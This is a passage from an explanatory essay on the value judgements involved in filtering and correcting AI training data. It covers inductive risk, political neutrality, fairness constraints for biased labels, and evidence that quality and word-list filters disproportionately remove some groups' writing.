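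Some comparisons need no such decision. For anyone who dislikes both kinds of mistake, a filter that kept 120 abusive documents and lost 900 harmless ones would be worse than either filter in the table, and one that kept 30 and lost 150 would be better than either. Heather Douglas makes the same point about animal experiments in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). With a given test, a scientist can reduce false alarms only by missing more real effects, but a more accurate test can reduce both errors. Better tests cost money, however, and a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

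### Who counts the abusive documents?

In the example, exactly 300 documents were abusive by assumption. In practice someone has to decide which documents are abusive, and Douglas describes how hard such sorting can be even for experts. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. For the 1990 count, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists used new standards designed to make the classification clearer. They still disagreed, and decided by majority vote.

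A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, which could lead to lax regulation and more illness. Calling every borderline slide cancerous could lead to needless costs for industry. Douglas concludes that pathologists have to consider which error would be worse. The higher doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers in other ways, so the pathologists could tell which rats had eaten dioxin, and hiding this information from them would not have ensured that their mistakes fell evenly on both groups.

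People who label text for abuse face similar borderline cases, such as an insult between friends or a slur that someone quotes to condemn it. Hiding the author's name would remove one source of prejudice, but labellers can often infer the author's politics from the text. A labeller who consistently resolves doubtful cases against one side will produce slanted labels even if they judge every clear case correctly.

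### Could the developer leave the weighing to others?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test for active virus. That result might be enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child, so a scientist who only declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both.

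A publisher of training data could follow this advice by keeping all 10,000 documents and labeling each with an estimated probability that it is abusive. The maker of a children's tutor could then filter strictly, while someone building a program to detect abuse could keep everything, because they need examples of abuse. This has a clear advantage over deletion, because users of the data can't restore documents the publisher has deleted.

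Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and that this may be wrong too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the objection was one of the most serious against his view. He also conceded that his view did not resemble ordinary science, where textbooks list the laws of electricity and magnetism without saying how probable they are.

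Judges across the United States use COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its maker leaves the decision to the judge, but Johnson cites evidence that such scores sway rulings, often increasing disparities in sentencing. A published probability of abuse could influence developers in a similar way, especially if it came with a recommended cut-off that most of them never changed.

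Betz defends the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. He wants elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, to set a society's goals. He proposes that scientists weaken a finding until it is about as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its report authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, authors should just say that a process is poorly understood, and at the highest they can give a full probability distribution. Scientists can also report what follows from each of several assumptions without endorsing any of them.

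The filter example contains a finding of this kind. The strict filter is better if keeping one abusive document is worse than losing 8.3 harmless ones. This is true whatever one thinks of abuse, so people with opposite values can agree on it.

Critics doubt that hedging can remove every value judgement. Douglas objects that someone must still decide whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replies that if the statement is cautious enough, the remaining doubt matters no more to policy than doubt about whether the Earth is a disk. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, sides with Rudner and argues that science advisers can't avoid value judgements in practice.

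Even if Betz is right about advice, training a model is an action. A developer can publish the figure of 8.3 with all its conditions, but must then train the model on particular documents, each with a particular weight. Jeffrey and Betz show how the publisher of a corpus can describe it without deciding which mistakes matter more, but whoever trains the model must then make that decision.

### Valuing accuracy and favouring a party

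The argument so far supports the claim that building a corpus involves values. Accuracy is also a value, so it doesn't follow that every corpus favours somebody's politics, although people who distrust all corrections often draw that conclusion.

Defenders of the value-free ideal want to exclude only social, ethical and political values. They usually accept the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's list of accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which are often called epistemic values because they concern knowledge. An editor who corrects the year of a battle acts on accuracy, a value that historians on both sides share.

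Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to argue that the two kinds of value can't be cleanly separated. Consistency with accepted theories looks neutral, for instance, but if those theories took shape while scientists ignored women, favoring consistency will help keep women overlooked. Johnson's main example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. The people running the trials hadn't considered that women's bodies process the drug differently on average, and about twenty years later researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a society that treats men as the standard case.

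Social values plausibly affected whom the researchers thought to study. But their mistake was factual, and ordinary measurement exposed it. Greater accuracy would have prevented the harm, so the case gives little reason to regard accuracy as just another political preference.

In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Sterkenburg also accepts Johnson's argument only in part. He finds some of its steps "too quick", since engineers often have good epistemic reasons for choosing one algorithm over another. But he agrees that putting those reasons into practice inevitably brings in other value judgements.

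Sterkenburg also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward. If a choice counts as value-laden whenever values helped to cause it, then all science is trivially value-laden, because somebody wanted to do the research. It is more informative to look at people's reasons, and to separate the reason that moved someone to act from the reason that justifies the action. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing home company votes for better healthcare for the elderly because it will make him money, although the gaps in their care may justify the measure.

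The same can be true of a corrector. Musk might want to fix an entry because the error flatters his opponents, but the correction is still justified if court records show the entry is wrong. A political motive is a reason to check the correction carefully, and particularly to check whether he also fixes errors that flatter his allies, but it doesn't make the corrected sentence biased.

Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence to demand, given the harm each mistake would cause, but are not evidence that a claim is true. A corrector may therefore ask for stronger proof before deleting a warning about a medicine than before deleting a film star's height, but deleting the warning because it embarrasses the manufacturer would be illegitimate. A corrector could still abuse this rule by demanding impossibly strong proof for every unwelcome claim and calling it caution. Applying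 the same standard to claims on both sides, and publishing it, would make this abuse easier to catch.

The argument that values are everywhere also relies on some judgements that don't depend on values. The philosopher Robert Hudson makes this point about the whole debate, although he thinks Betz's hedging has problems too. In the filter example, the figure of 8.3 is meaningful only if the strict filter lost 900 harmless documents, which we can check by counting once "harmless" is defined.

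### Leaving the data alone is also a choice

Leaving the data uncorrected also involves values. Using no filter is one of the three options in the table, and it is best only under a particular weighing of harms. The lax filter removes 180 abusive documents but also loses 150 harmless ones, so using no filter is better only if keeping an abusive document is less than about 0.83 (150 ÷ 180) times as bad as losing a harmless one. A developer who skips filtering without thinking about this still ends up with a corpus that suits people who hold that view.

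Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply this point to politics in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that taking no action implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger. If a corpus contains twice as many articles from one party's supporters as from the other's, leaving it unchanged preserves that advantage.

Correcting data can be more dangerous than leaving them alone, because a company that rewrites a corpus can slant it against a particular opponent. The slant of an uncorrected corpus comes from millions of writers, and nobody can direct it that way. People who fear concentrated power therefore have a reason to prefer an uncorrected corpus, even one that is somewhat more slanted. That preference is itself a value judgement, and a developer who acts on it should say so.

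Corpora that all reflect people's values can still differ in how biased they are. People chose the contents of both Olmo 3's pretraining data and its post-training data, but the post-training data are much further from an even political balance. Saying only that "all data are biased" gives no reason to prefer either.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues accept that complete political neutrality is impossible, but think developers should try to approximate it. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

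They give several reasons why neutrality can't be complete. The idea of neutrality already favours tolerance over its opposites. A position halfway between left and right isn't neutral, because it is the position of moderates. Neutrality is also hard to check, because nobody can foresee all the effects of a choice or be certain of the chooser's intentions.

The effect of choosing data can also differ from what the chooser intended. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, argued that no one could achieve all three together, and thought neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible". For example, a spam filter's designer may have no political aim, but if one party's supporters run more of the websites that look like spam, the filter will remove more of that party's writing. The designer may therefore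 be right that the filter is neutral in aim even if critics are right that its effect is not neutral.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its answer as slanted. A system as a whole can treat all users alike, mirror each user's views, or come with documentation of its biases. The eighth way is to have many systems with different leanings, so users can compare them.

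Two of these proposals conflict, because a chatbot that gives a socialist and a conservative the same answer about taxes can't also mirror each user's views. Both policies are arguably neutral, and choosing between them means deciding whether equal treatment matters more than letting users have the assistant they want.

The team also tested its scheme on models from 2024 and early 2025. When asked for political opinions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while the Chinese model R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. But more balance wasn't always better. The researchers thought statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights deserved a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views on them 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17% of the time. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its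 own, and two people who checked a small sample agreed with its labels about 75% of the time.

Most of these techniques change what a model says after training, but some would also work for a corpus. Developers can include the reasonable views on a disputed question, document which sources they removed and why, and publish several versions of the data. Fisher and colleagues warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so balancing them evenly could add misinformation. They also admit that people disagree about which views are reasonable.

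Douglas raises a deeper objection in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, arguing that freedom from values is a bad ideal, so coming closer to it is no improvement. The filter example supports her, because a developer who tried not to think about harm and just minimised the number of mistakes would have settled on a ratio of one to one without noticing. Dressel's *Inductive risk* states a more modest ideal, that scientists should avoid *significant* value judgements "as much as possible". That would still be the wrong advice for someone choosing a filter, who must make a significant value judgement and should make it openly.

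But political neutrality is a different goal from freedom from values. A developer who cares a great deal about keeping abuse out of a corpus can still apply the same definition of abuse to both parties' supporters. Douglas's objection doesn't apply to that kind of even-handedness, which developers can achieve to a greater or lesser degree.

Anyone who builds a corpus has to accept some mistakes and omissions to avoid others, and the data don't determine how much weight each should get. Every corpus therefore involves value judgements, including one that nobody has corrected. This doesn't establish that a particular correction favours a party. To find out whether it does, and by how much compared with the text it replaced, people have to agree on a baseline and then measure.

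## When can a correction remove bias rather than move it?

To tell whether a correction is right, we need to know how the data went wrong as well as agree on a baseline. Suppose a company trains a program to pick out qualified job applicants, using a hiring manager's past judgements of 100 people from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Labelled qualified | Labelled unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 50 |
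| Group B | 30 | 70 |

The manager may have judged everyone correctly, in which case group B had fewer qualified people. Or each group may have had 50 qualified people, and the manager wrongly turned down 20 of the 50 in group B. Nobody can tell from the table which happened, because both histories produce the same four numbers. A developer who relabels 20 people in group B as qualified can repair the data if the manager was prejudiced, but adds 20 false labels if the manager was right.

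Even if the manager was prejudiced, the developer has to relabel the right 20 people. Only 20 of the 70 people labelled unqualified in group B are qualified, so a random 20 would include about six of them. About 14 unqualified people would be wrongly relabelled as qualified, and about 14 qualified people would still be labelled unqualified. The data would look fair because each group would have 50 people labelled qualified, but it would contain about 29 wrong labels instead of 20.

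Evidence from outside the data could settle the question. The company could randomly choose ten of the 70 people from group B whom the manager rejected and give them a trial at the job. If the manager had wrongly rejected 20 of the 70, the ten would include at least one qualified person about 97% of the time. If the manager was right about all 70, none of the ten would be qualified. This works only if the people who judge the trial don't share the manager's prejudice.

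Text raises the same problem. A corpus may contain few biographies of women engineers because there were few women engineers, or because writers ignored them. Most of the formal research, however, deals with programs that sort people into two classes. These programs are much easier to analyse than language models.

### Two assumptions about the data

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe the problem in general terms. They separate the qualities a decision should depend on (the construct space) from the measurements people have (the observed space). For example, a college may care about an applicant's grit but can see only the applicant's answers to a survey about grit. The decisions form a third space. Each space has a distance measure that represents how alike two people are for the purpose at hand.

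A procedure is fair, on their definition, if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. Since nobody can observe the construct space, anyone who claims that a procedure is fair has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get" means that measuring people barely changes the distances between them. In the hiring example, the manager's labels are right, give or take small errors.
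- "We're all equal" means that the groups look nearly the same in the construct space. A large gap in the labels must then come from the way somebody measured people.

Each assumption justifies a different treatment of the data. If the measurements are accurate, the company should treat applicants with similar measurements alike, and forcing equal results for the two groups would be unfair to individuals. If the groups are equal and the measurements are skewed, the company should aim for equal results, and trusting the measurements would discriminate against group B. Friedler and colleagues observe that methods that change the data before training can be seen as attempts to reconstruct the construct space on the assumption that the groups are equal.

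The assumption that the labels are accurate and the assumption that both groups have equal numbers of qualified people can both be false. Suppose 50 people in group A and 40 in group B were qualified, but the manager labelled ten of those 40 as unqualified. Leaving the data alone keeps those ten people out. Raising group B's total to 50 adds at least ten false labels, even if the developer first finds the ten people whom the manager misjudged, and so reverses the bias in group B's favour. To avoid both mistakes, the developer needs to know how much of the recorded gap is real, which can't be learned from either assumption.

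People can also adopt "we're all equal" as a policy without believing it as a fact. A college might accept that applicants from bad schools are less prepared and still want to admit them at the same rate as others, because they didn't choose their schools. This policy doesn't depend on how prepared the applicants are, so two people who both want to "correct" the admissions data may have a disagreement that no evidence about applicants will resolve. It helps to find that out before arguing over the statistics.

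### Which corrections recover the right answer?

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assume that the two groups are equally qualified and ask which corrections undo damage to the training data. They consider two kinds of damage, in which randomly chosen qualified members of group B are either missing from the data or labeled wrongly. A correction succeeds if a program trained on the damaged data with that correction learns the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the true data.

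Suppose the applicants in the hiring example now have work records, and half of each group of 100 has a strong one. If 70% of people with strong records and 30% of people with weak records are qualified, each group has 50 qualified people. The best rule is to accept everyone with a strong record and reject everyone else. In each group, this rule makes 30 mistakes, accepting 15 unqualified people and rejecting 15 qualified ones. Now suppose the manager mislabels 40% of the qualified people in group B as unqualified.

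| Group B | Truly qualified | Labelled qualified | Labelled unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record (50 people) | 35 | 21 | 29 |
| Weak record (50 people) | 15 | 9 | 41 |

Most people in group B with strong records are now labelled "unqualified". A program trained to match the labels does best by rejecting everyone in group B, because this disagrees with 30 labels, while the rule that most accurately predicts who is qualified disagrees with 38. The program therefore extends a bias against some qualified people in group B to all of them, and makes 50 real mistakes in the group instead of 30.

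One remedy is a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the program to accept the same share of the qualified people in each group. The developer can check this only against the manager's labels, but here that is good enough, even without finding out which labels are wrong. Because the mislabelling was random, people with strong records make up 70% of those labelled qualified in both group A (35 of 50) and group B (21 of 30), so the best rule satisfies the constraint. The program can now reject all of group B only if it also rejects all of group A. That would disagree with 80 labels, while the best rule disagrees with 68, so the program chooses the best rule.

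A stricter constraint, equalised odds, also requires the program to accept the same share of the people labelled unqualified in each group. This rules out the best rule, which accepts 15 of the 50 people labelled unqualified in group A, or 30%, and 29 of the 70 in group B, or 41%. The rates differ because the manager mislabelled 14 of those 29 people, who are in fact qualified, and the constraint counts accepting them as the program's mistake.

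Reweighting the data also works here. The developer could count each person labelled qualified in group B about 2.33 times, so that people labelled qualified make up half of the group, as in group A. Among people with strong records, the 21 labelled qualified then count as 49, against 29 labelled unqualified, and the program accepts them. Among people with weak records, the nine labelled qualified count as 21, against 41 labelled unqualified, and the program rejects them.

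Blum and Stangl's results for the three corrections are as follows.

| Correction | Qualified people missing | Qualified people mislabelled | Both kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works within limits | Works within limits | Works within limits |
| Equalised odds | Works within limits | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Fails |

Reweighting fails in the last column because unqualified people may be missing as well. Suppose group B has 80 people, of whom 20 are qualified. Two-thirds of the unqualified people go missing, leaving 20 unqualified people, and half of the qualified people get the wrong label. Ten of the remaining 40 people are then labeled qualified, which is a quarter, the same as the true proportion. A developer who compares group totals would see nothing to correct.

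The limits on equal opportunity are fairly generous. It works whenever group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, however many qualified people are missing or mislabelled, short of all of them. Outside that range it can fail. If the only damage is that qualified people are missing, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

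where r is group B's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate and β is the share of group B's qualified members who remain in the data. If r is 0.5, η is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the left side is −0.07. The program then does best by rejecting everyone in both groups, which is equal treatment of a useless kind.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the general conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extended the result to cases where the best rule's errors are spread unevenly. They also derived conditions under which a simpler constraint works: demographic parity, which requires the program to accept the same share of each group. Blum and Stangl had dismissed this constraint after giving an example where it fails.

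All of this depends on the groups being equally qualified. Suppose instead that the manager labelled everyone correctly, so only 21 of the 50 people with strong records in group B are qualified. Equal opportunity and reweighting would still make the program accept all 50, and its mistakes in group B would rise from 30 to 38. The same correction prevents 20 mistakes if the manager was prejudiced. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal rates may not be realistic everywhere, but they point to evidence that some crimes are about equally common in different groups even though arrest rates differ.

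The 2025 study *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found in experiments that wrong labels made models considerably less fair than underrepresentation did. If a company noticed that its data had too few applicants from group B and collected more, but had the same manager label them, it would be fixing the less harmful problem.

### Measuring with the same faulty labels

Developers usually test a model on data they have held back from training. If the same manager labelled those data, the test repeats the manager's mistakes. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers trained models to outline objects in images, deliberately corrupted the outlines for one group, and kept the clean ones for comparison. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% on a set of celebrity photographs, the gap in accuracy between the groups shrank from 11.4%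 to 10.0% when measured with the corrupted outlines, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured with the clean ones. The researchers call this the "biased ruler effect" and warn that a developer who tries to close the apparent gap could widen the real one.

Without clean labels, a developer can still try to stop the model from learning the prejudice. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers labels shifted up or down according to a person's group. A model reproduces the shift only to the extent that its inputs reveal the group. The paper therefore recommends scoring applications on a rubric of stated criteria instead of giving the model the full text, in which hobbies or turns of phrase may reveal an applicant's gender. Nobody needs to know how large the shift was to do this. But someone still has to choose the criteria, and the paper notes that a model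 can treat groups differently even after learning from unbiased labels.

### Why some standards cannot hold together

If two groups really do differ, reasonable standards of fairness conflict, so people can still disagree about what is fair even when the data is perfectly accurate. The best-known case is COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that US judges use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races.

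Both were right about the numbers, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains. Let p be the prevalence, meaning the share of a group who reoffend. Let PPV be the precision, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and FNR the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low-risk. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk rating anyway. These are related by

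FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2 in both groups. If the first group has 100 people and a prevalence of 0.5, the program correctly flags 40 of the 50 reoffenders. For the precision to be 0.8, it must also flag 10 of the 50 people who won't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 0.20. If the second group has 100 people and a prevalence of 0.2, the program correctly flags 16 of the 20 reoffenders and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80 people, so the false positive rate is 0.05. A person who won't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group, even though the precision and miss rate are the same in both.

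Chouldechova applied this to records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With those rates, if precision is equal for both groups, their error rates must differ in some way. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability. They wanted a score of 30%, for example, to mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend to do so too. A score can meet all of these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates. It can come close to meeting them only if one of those cases is close to true.

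A correction that removes a disparity by one standard can create one by another. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept its precision equal across races but lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to match that for white defendants, it would have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Letting the precision differ would reduce accuracy much less, and Chouldechova thinks it may be the better choice in some cases, but then a judge should read the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) proposes a method for compromising between such standards, but cautions that the method can't undo errors in the records themselves.

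The COMPAS records may well contain such errors. They record who came to the attention of the police again, not who committed another crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the gap between 51% and 39% is mislabelling, as with the prejudiced manager. The conflict between the standards would then be smaller than it looks, and would disappear if the true rates were equal.

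### Cases where someone could check

Correction has worked in some cases where researchers had a standard from outside the training data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program predicted each patient's costs, and the health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But because Black patients had less access to care, the health systems spent less on them than on White patients who were just as sick.

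The data came from a large academic hospital with 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The developers had picked the wrong thing to predict. Checking the costs in the data for errors would not have revealed this, because the costs were accurate. The researchers could show it because the hospital also had diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, which measure health more directly than costs do.

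They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also retrained the program to predict a combination of health and cost, and HealthExec reports that this cut the bias by 84%. "Bias" here meant the extra chronic conditions Black patients had compared with White patients with the same score, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health care research foundation.

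Checking a target in this way may not take much data. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compared chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs as possible targets. It found that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records, was enough to identify the least biased one.

Even with health records, the hospital still had to make choices. Counting chronic conditions gives arthritis the same weight as kidney failure, and a doctor might reasonably object. The programs were also meant for the patients who would benefit most, and the health systems assumed these were the sickest. A hospital that prioritized the patients a nurse could help most might enrol different people, with a different racial balance.

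Face analysis offers a simpler standard, because software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph can be checked against the gender recorded for that photograph. In 2018, an audit called Gender Shades published error rates for products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, got 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women wrong, compared with overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%.

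The contrast suggests that public criticism pushed the three companies to improve, though they may have differed from Amazon and Kairos in other ways. The audit tested finished products from the outside, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better training data. Lower error rates also didn't settle whether software should sort people into two genders by their looks, or what its buyers should be allowed to do with it. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that they still found the real-world effects of such audits hard to understand.

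The simplest correction is fixing a label that is obviously wrong, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten widely used test sets, using an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and people to check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Correcting or removing them did not change how the models ranked on these tests, so an error can be well worth fixing even if it didn't favour any particular model.

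Many of these labels could be checked against the picture itself. Some choices remained, because a photograph may show both a dog and a ball, and a test that allows only one label per picture needs a rule for which to prefer. An algorithm that flags labels for people to check can also introduce bias if it flags one group's labels more readily than another's. A developer can look for this by having people check a random sample of the unflagged labels.

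Much of the text that language models learn from has no correct answers to check a correction against. A developer could even out the left lean in Olmo 3's main pretraining data by counting each right-leaning document about 1.8 times, much as Blum and Stangl reweight group B. But in their model the extra weight stands in for real qualified people whom the data misrepresent, and a company could find some of them. There is no true number of right-leaning documents to recover, so the 1.8 is correct only for someone who has already decided that the two sides should be equal.

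## Whose writing do data filters take out?

When developers remove text from a corpus, it is often because a program scored it as low quality or found a forbidden word in it. They are usually trying to get rid of spam and obscenity, not to correct a bias. But people differ in what they write about and how they write, so a filter whose rules don't mention any group can still make some groups' writing rarer. Researchers can measure this in the corpus before anyone trains a model on it.

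### How a quality filter scores a page

OpenAI used an influential design for GPT-3 in 2020. The developer gathers reference text that seems good, such as Wikipedia, books and news, along with a random sample of web pages. A classifier learns which words and short phrases are more common in the reference text, and gives each one a positive or negative weight. To score a new page, it adds up the weights of the words on the page to get a total, s, and converts that into a number between 0 and 1:

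score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose "according to" has a weight of 1.2, "election" 0.8, "my" −0.5 and "lol" −1.5. A page with the first two has a total of 2 and a score of 0.88, while a page with the last two has a total of −2 and a score of 0.12. A developer with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the first page and drop the second. OpenAI made pages with higher scores more likely to stay in, rather than using a fixed threshold.

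The score measures how closely a page resembles the reference text. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the page is true.

### Which school newspapers scored high

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and tested it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers are useful here because they are the same kind of publication but come from very different places. The team matched each school to official data on its size, local house prices and education levels, and how rural its county was.

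Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban places scored higher. Each difference had a small effect. Doubling local home values, for example, went with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score. But the effects add up. One public school might have 2,000 students in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 250 students in an entirely rural county, where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The team's equation predicts an average score about 14 points higher for the first school.

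These characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural newspapers scored well. Part of the gap may also come from subject matter, which the comparison between schools did not control for. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

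The filter's scores agreed poorly with other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. A filter like this would therefore do little about the falsehoods that Musk wants to delete. On 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, the filter's scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question affected the scores far more, and essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored especially high. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize tended to score lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and lower even than fan fiction.

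The most likely explanation is that the filter passed on the slant of its reference text. One of that text's three sources was OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men, and 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. School newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score higher, so a filter with no political rule might still tilt a corpus politically. If the slant comes from the reference text, this is substitution, and changing the reference text should change whose writing the filter keeps.

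### Changing the reference text

For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creator, such as "About me", and used software to extract the creator's interests, occupation and location. They then took another page from each site and ran it through ten filters. Four were quality classifiers that differed only in the text used as an example of high quality.

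The table shows the social roles whose pages scored best and worst. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to a person's role, about 10% of each role's pages would be in the top tenth of scores and about 10% in the bottom tenth.

| Reference text | Role most often in the top tenth | Role most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText | Correspondent (38%) | Home inspector (33%) |
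| OpenWebText | Game developer (43%) | Home inspector (31%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent (32%) | Quilter (25%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureate (35%) | Wedding planner (21%) |

Filters that used links popular on Reddit as their standard favoured writing by game developers and data scientists, while those that used Wikipedia favoured writing by sopranos, conductors and composers. The source text was the same each time, so the difference came from the filter developer's choice of standard. This is good evidence that changing the standard can replace one slant in a corpus with another, although it doesn't show that a model trained on that corpus would share the slant.

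Some groups scored low on the quality filters that compared pages with a reference text, whichever text was used. Estate agents and home inspectors scored badly, perhaps because many of their pages are advertisements, which a developer might be happy to remove. But people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score slightly lower on all of these filters.

Filters based on simple rules also removed some groups' pages more often than others'. One widely used set of rules removes pages that are too short, too repetitive or lacking in common words such as "the" and "of". It removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion, compared with 19% from sites about law, and 42% of jewellery designers' pages, compared with 16% of counsellors'. Many of the fashion pages were product lists that probably consisted mostly of pictures in their original form.

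Lucy and colleagues found that the same filter rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. They had expected the filters to remove more of individuals' pages, because individuals lack an organisation's editors.

The other four filters were programs that identify English text. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages were in two languages, and others were in English but full of local names, which the software misidentified as another language. Asian sites scored lowest even after the team adjusted for differences in topic. A country's scores had no significant relationship with the size of its economy, so the filters weren't simply favoring rich countries.

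### Forbidden words

Google built its C4 corpus from a 2019 copy of the web and filtered it more crudely, deleting every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without this step and found that it removed 30 million of 395 million documents, about one in 13.

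Only about 31% of the removed documents in a large sample were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

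Dodge and colleagues also used software to estimate which dialect of English each document was in. The word list removed 42% of the documents labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. The gap is partly due to slurs that members of a group may use in a friendly way among themselves, because the list removes those documents along with the ones where outsiders use the same words as insults.

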